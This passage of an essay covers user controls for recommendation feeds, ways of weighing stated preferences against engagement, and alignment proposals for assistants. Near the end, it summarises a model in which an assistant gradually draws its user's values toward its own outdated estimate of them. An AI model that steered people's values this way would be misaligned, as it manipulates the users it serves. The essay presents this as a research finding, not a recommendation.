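Social media companies now offer weaker controls of this kind. In June 2026 Threads, Meta's text-based network, launched "Your Algo", which lets users privately ask for more or less of a topic for one, three or seven days, according to WeRSM's *Your Social Feed Is Becoming Something You Can Negotiate*. An earlier version, "Dear Algo", required a public post. PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that Meta's examples for Dear Algo were passing interests, such as a live basketball game or a television show the user hadn't watched yet. An expiry date suits those cases and limits the damage from a forgotten request. It is less useful to someone trying to give up gambling, who would have to renew the request every week.

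Instagram's version lasts longer. "Your Algorithm" shows users a summary of the interests it has inferred and lets them add or remove topics. Arab News' *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025) reports that it launched in the United States for short videos in December 2025, and Instagram has since extended it to the Explore page and the main feed, according to Social Media Today. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues describe the system behind it in *CLEAR* (2026). A user's edits override anything the system infers later and stay in force until the user changes them, so if someone removes reality television on Sunday, watching some on Tuesday doesn't undo the removal.

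On TikTok, watching can override an earlier request. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran automated accounts that showed an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Some accounts then marked every video on the topic "Not Interested", while others just skipped them. After 200 videos, half of each group started watching the topic again, and the other half carried on as before. The topic came back in 5 of 15 runs for accounts that had used the button, and in 11 of 15 for those that had only skipped. (The researchers counted it as back if an account saw significantly more of it than its counterpart that was still rejecting it.)

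The button worked better than skipping, but its effect didn't always last. Whether it should last depends on the person. A cook who took a month off wants the recipes back, while a gambler who has lapsed may want the platform to keep following the earlier request. If both simply watch the videos, their viewing history looks the same, which is a reason to let users say how long a request should last and what may cancel it.

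### Whether the controls help

What people ask for can differ greatly from what they engage with. When Kim and colleagues had young adults arrange their own news feeds, those feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did. A platform that collects both kinds of evidence therefore has to decide how much weight to give each.

When 393 users reviewed the interests that Guo and colleagues' system had inferred, they judged about 88.5 per cent of them accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41 per cent came from content they had watched without being interested in the subject.

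Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe another Meta system, which combines requests with predicted engagement in a single score:

score = α × match with the user's stated preferences + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

Suppose a cooking video scores 0.9 for match and 0.3 for engagement, and a celebrity clip scores 0.2 and 0.8. The cooking video ranks higher only if α is above about 0.42. The system also removes posts that clearly conflict with what the user has asked for. For the remaining posts, the designer decides how much the user's requests count relative to their habits by choosing α, and the user may never learn its value.

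In a test lasting several months with adults in the United States and Canada, the system reduced the rate at which users dismissed posts by 1.7 per cent and the rate at which they disliked them by 2.7 per cent. Adding new feedback buttons without changing the ranking did not significantly reduce either rate, so the gain came from acting on what users said. The improvements are small, perhaps because few people use such controls. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that users who rarely give feedback mostly get the ordinary ranking.

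The results for people who do use them are mixed. On Instagram, users who had added interests liked 11.6 per cent of the videos that matched those interests and 9.9 per cent of the other recommendations. But they skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10 per cent less time on each. Guo and colleagues didn't ask these users whether they were better off, and a like is a quick reaction too. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) reports a small study with users of the film site Letterboxd, whose satisfaction with recommendations averaged 5.7 out of 7 when they could steer them in their own words and 4.9 when they couldn't.

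Putting a preference into words is also hard. Some participants in *Bonsai* (2025), a study of feeds built from written requests, struggled to do so and would have liked to give examples instead. Others already felt in control of their engagement-based feeds. *PILOT* (2025), which tested a feed-building tool on Bluesky, found that people used quick reactions while browsing, written rules when they wanted to be deliberate, and a record of their past inputs when something had gone wrong. This favours offering several controls, but having more controls also gives the platform more signals that can conflict.

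### Leaving some comparisons undecided

An agent doesn't have to assume that the viewer has a preference about every pair of options. It can keep a set of utility functions and rank one option above another only if every function in the set does. Bernheim and Rangel similarly leave a ranking undecided when choices change with the setting. The two models of the viewer rank the episode and sleep differently, so the agent would leave that pair unranked. It would still rank both above an episode that the viewer has already seen and hated.

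Benavoli and colleagues explain what goes wrong if a designer assumes that people can compare any two options. RLHF annotators usually have to pick one of two answers, even if they find them impossible to compare. They may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow, which looks irrational if they are assumed to always have a preference. A noisily rational model will treat the even split as a sign that the answers are equally good. Any small advantage, such as a neater layout, will then make the model rank one answer higher, although it might make no difference to the person. The remedy is to let annotators say that they can't choose, and to train the agent on a ranking that leaves those pairs unordered.

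An agent that leaves the two options unranked must still decide what to do at eleven o'clock. The viewer will probably go to bed if it stops and keep watching if it plays the next episode. The agent can show both options and wait, but it still has to decide what happens if the viewer does nothing. Leaving the comparison open is therefore more useful when the agent can hand over the choice than when its user wants it to act alone.

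### Standards for the agent's role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. They accept that an agent can maximise a single score in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade price against quality. Over a whole life, people's preferences change and conflict, and on some questions people have none. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role, which everyone with a stake would negotiate. The assistant would still use a person's preferences to work out what that person wants, but the standards would govern how it helps.

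They suggest some standards that a good assistant might meet. Such an assistant wouldn't assume that what someone wants in one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it would help the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It would let people's values change without manipulating them, and it might refuse to help them harm others. The authors think developers already do something like this without describing it that way, because annotators in RLHF often judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally would like it.

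In the viewer's case, such a standard might require the agent to mention the morning's plan once and then do as the viewer asks. The agent could follow this standard without knowing q, and outsiders could check whether it had, which is an advantage over relying on a claim about what the viewer would want on reflection.

But the standards can conflict in exactly the cases that cause trouble. Under the paper's standards, an assistant should respect a person's autonomy, but the person's values can take priority over their immediate requests. These standards conflict when a smoker who values health asks for cigarettes, and the ideal of a good assistant doesn't settle which one to follow. People who disagree about paternalism will disagree about what a good assistant would do. Negotiation might produce a rule that most people find acceptable, but until then, the company that makes the assistant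 will set the standard.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) develop the proposal further. They also worry that idealised preferences depend on outside judgements, and they recommend "thick models of value", which represent why people care about things and separate lasting values from addictions and passing fads. An assistant using such a model might check whether a person who asks about health wants energy and enjoyment or the longest possible life.

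Such a model also needs outside judgements. The researchers would count something as a value if most people recognise it as a legitimate one, which resembles Beck's use of widely shared beliefs to break ties. This makes the reliance on outside judgements more visible than it would be in a formula meant to recover what a person really wants, but a smoker with unusual values could still object. The researchers describe the work as mostly theoretical so far, with few systems in use.

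### Matching the design to the choice

Asking works best for slips. Someone about to pay a bill twice will want to know whenever the agent asks, so it doesn't matter which moment's answer has authority. Paying twice is also a mistake under the models of the person. When a slip is easy to reverse, such as a wrong filter on a search, the agent can even act before asking and let the person correct it.

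When people regret a habit, the moment of temptation is the worst time to ask them which preference counts. A rule set in advance is better because it turns a vague wish into an instruction from the person. For example, a smoker might tell a shopping agent to accept cigarette orders only if they are placed a day ahead. Many people never set such a rule, and an agent that set one for them would be overruling them. It would be sensible for the agent to suggest a rule at a calm moment and accept a refusal.

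In matters of taste, a person's preferences may contain no mistakes to correct. An agent that can't tell whether a listener prefers jazz or folk could alternate between them. A wrong guess does little harm, and alternating avoids training the listener to like whatever the agent picked first.

None of these designs works well for choices that change who a person is. Asking reveals only what the present self prefers, and a rule made in advance binds someone who may no longer share the values behind it. Pettigrew proposes weighing the values of a person's past, present and future selves. Voorhoeve's artist rates a banker's life at 0.3 now but would rate it at 1 once he was a banker. Suppose he rates his life as an artist at 0.8. If the future self gets weight w and the present self the rest, the banker's life scores 0.3 + 0.7w. That exceeds 0.8 only if the future self gets more than about 71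 per cent of the weight, and no record of the artist's choices shows what the weight should be.

An agent that simply stays loyal to what it has learned isn't neutral either. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an assistant that keeps an estimate M of its user's values V and gradually draws the user towards it. The user is also adapting to changing circumstances, which favour values E. Leaving out chance and the influence of friends, their rules are

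new M = M + λ(V − M)

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

Here λ is how fast the assistant learns, α is how strongly it influences the user (not the α in the feed's score), and w is how fast the user adapts. These equations imply that if circumstances change at a steady rate, the user eventually lags behind them by 1 + α/λ times as much as without the assistant. With α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, the lag is four times as large.

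The model treats any lag as a loss, so a dissident who resists a bad change in social norms would count as worse off. Tomašev and colleagues say that they are not making ethical claims. But the model does show how an assistant could unintentionally hold people to their old values. Learning faster would reduce the lag. With λ = 0.3 the lag is only twice as large, but an assistant that learns that fast is also more likely to mistake a smoker's bad week for a change in what the smoker wants.
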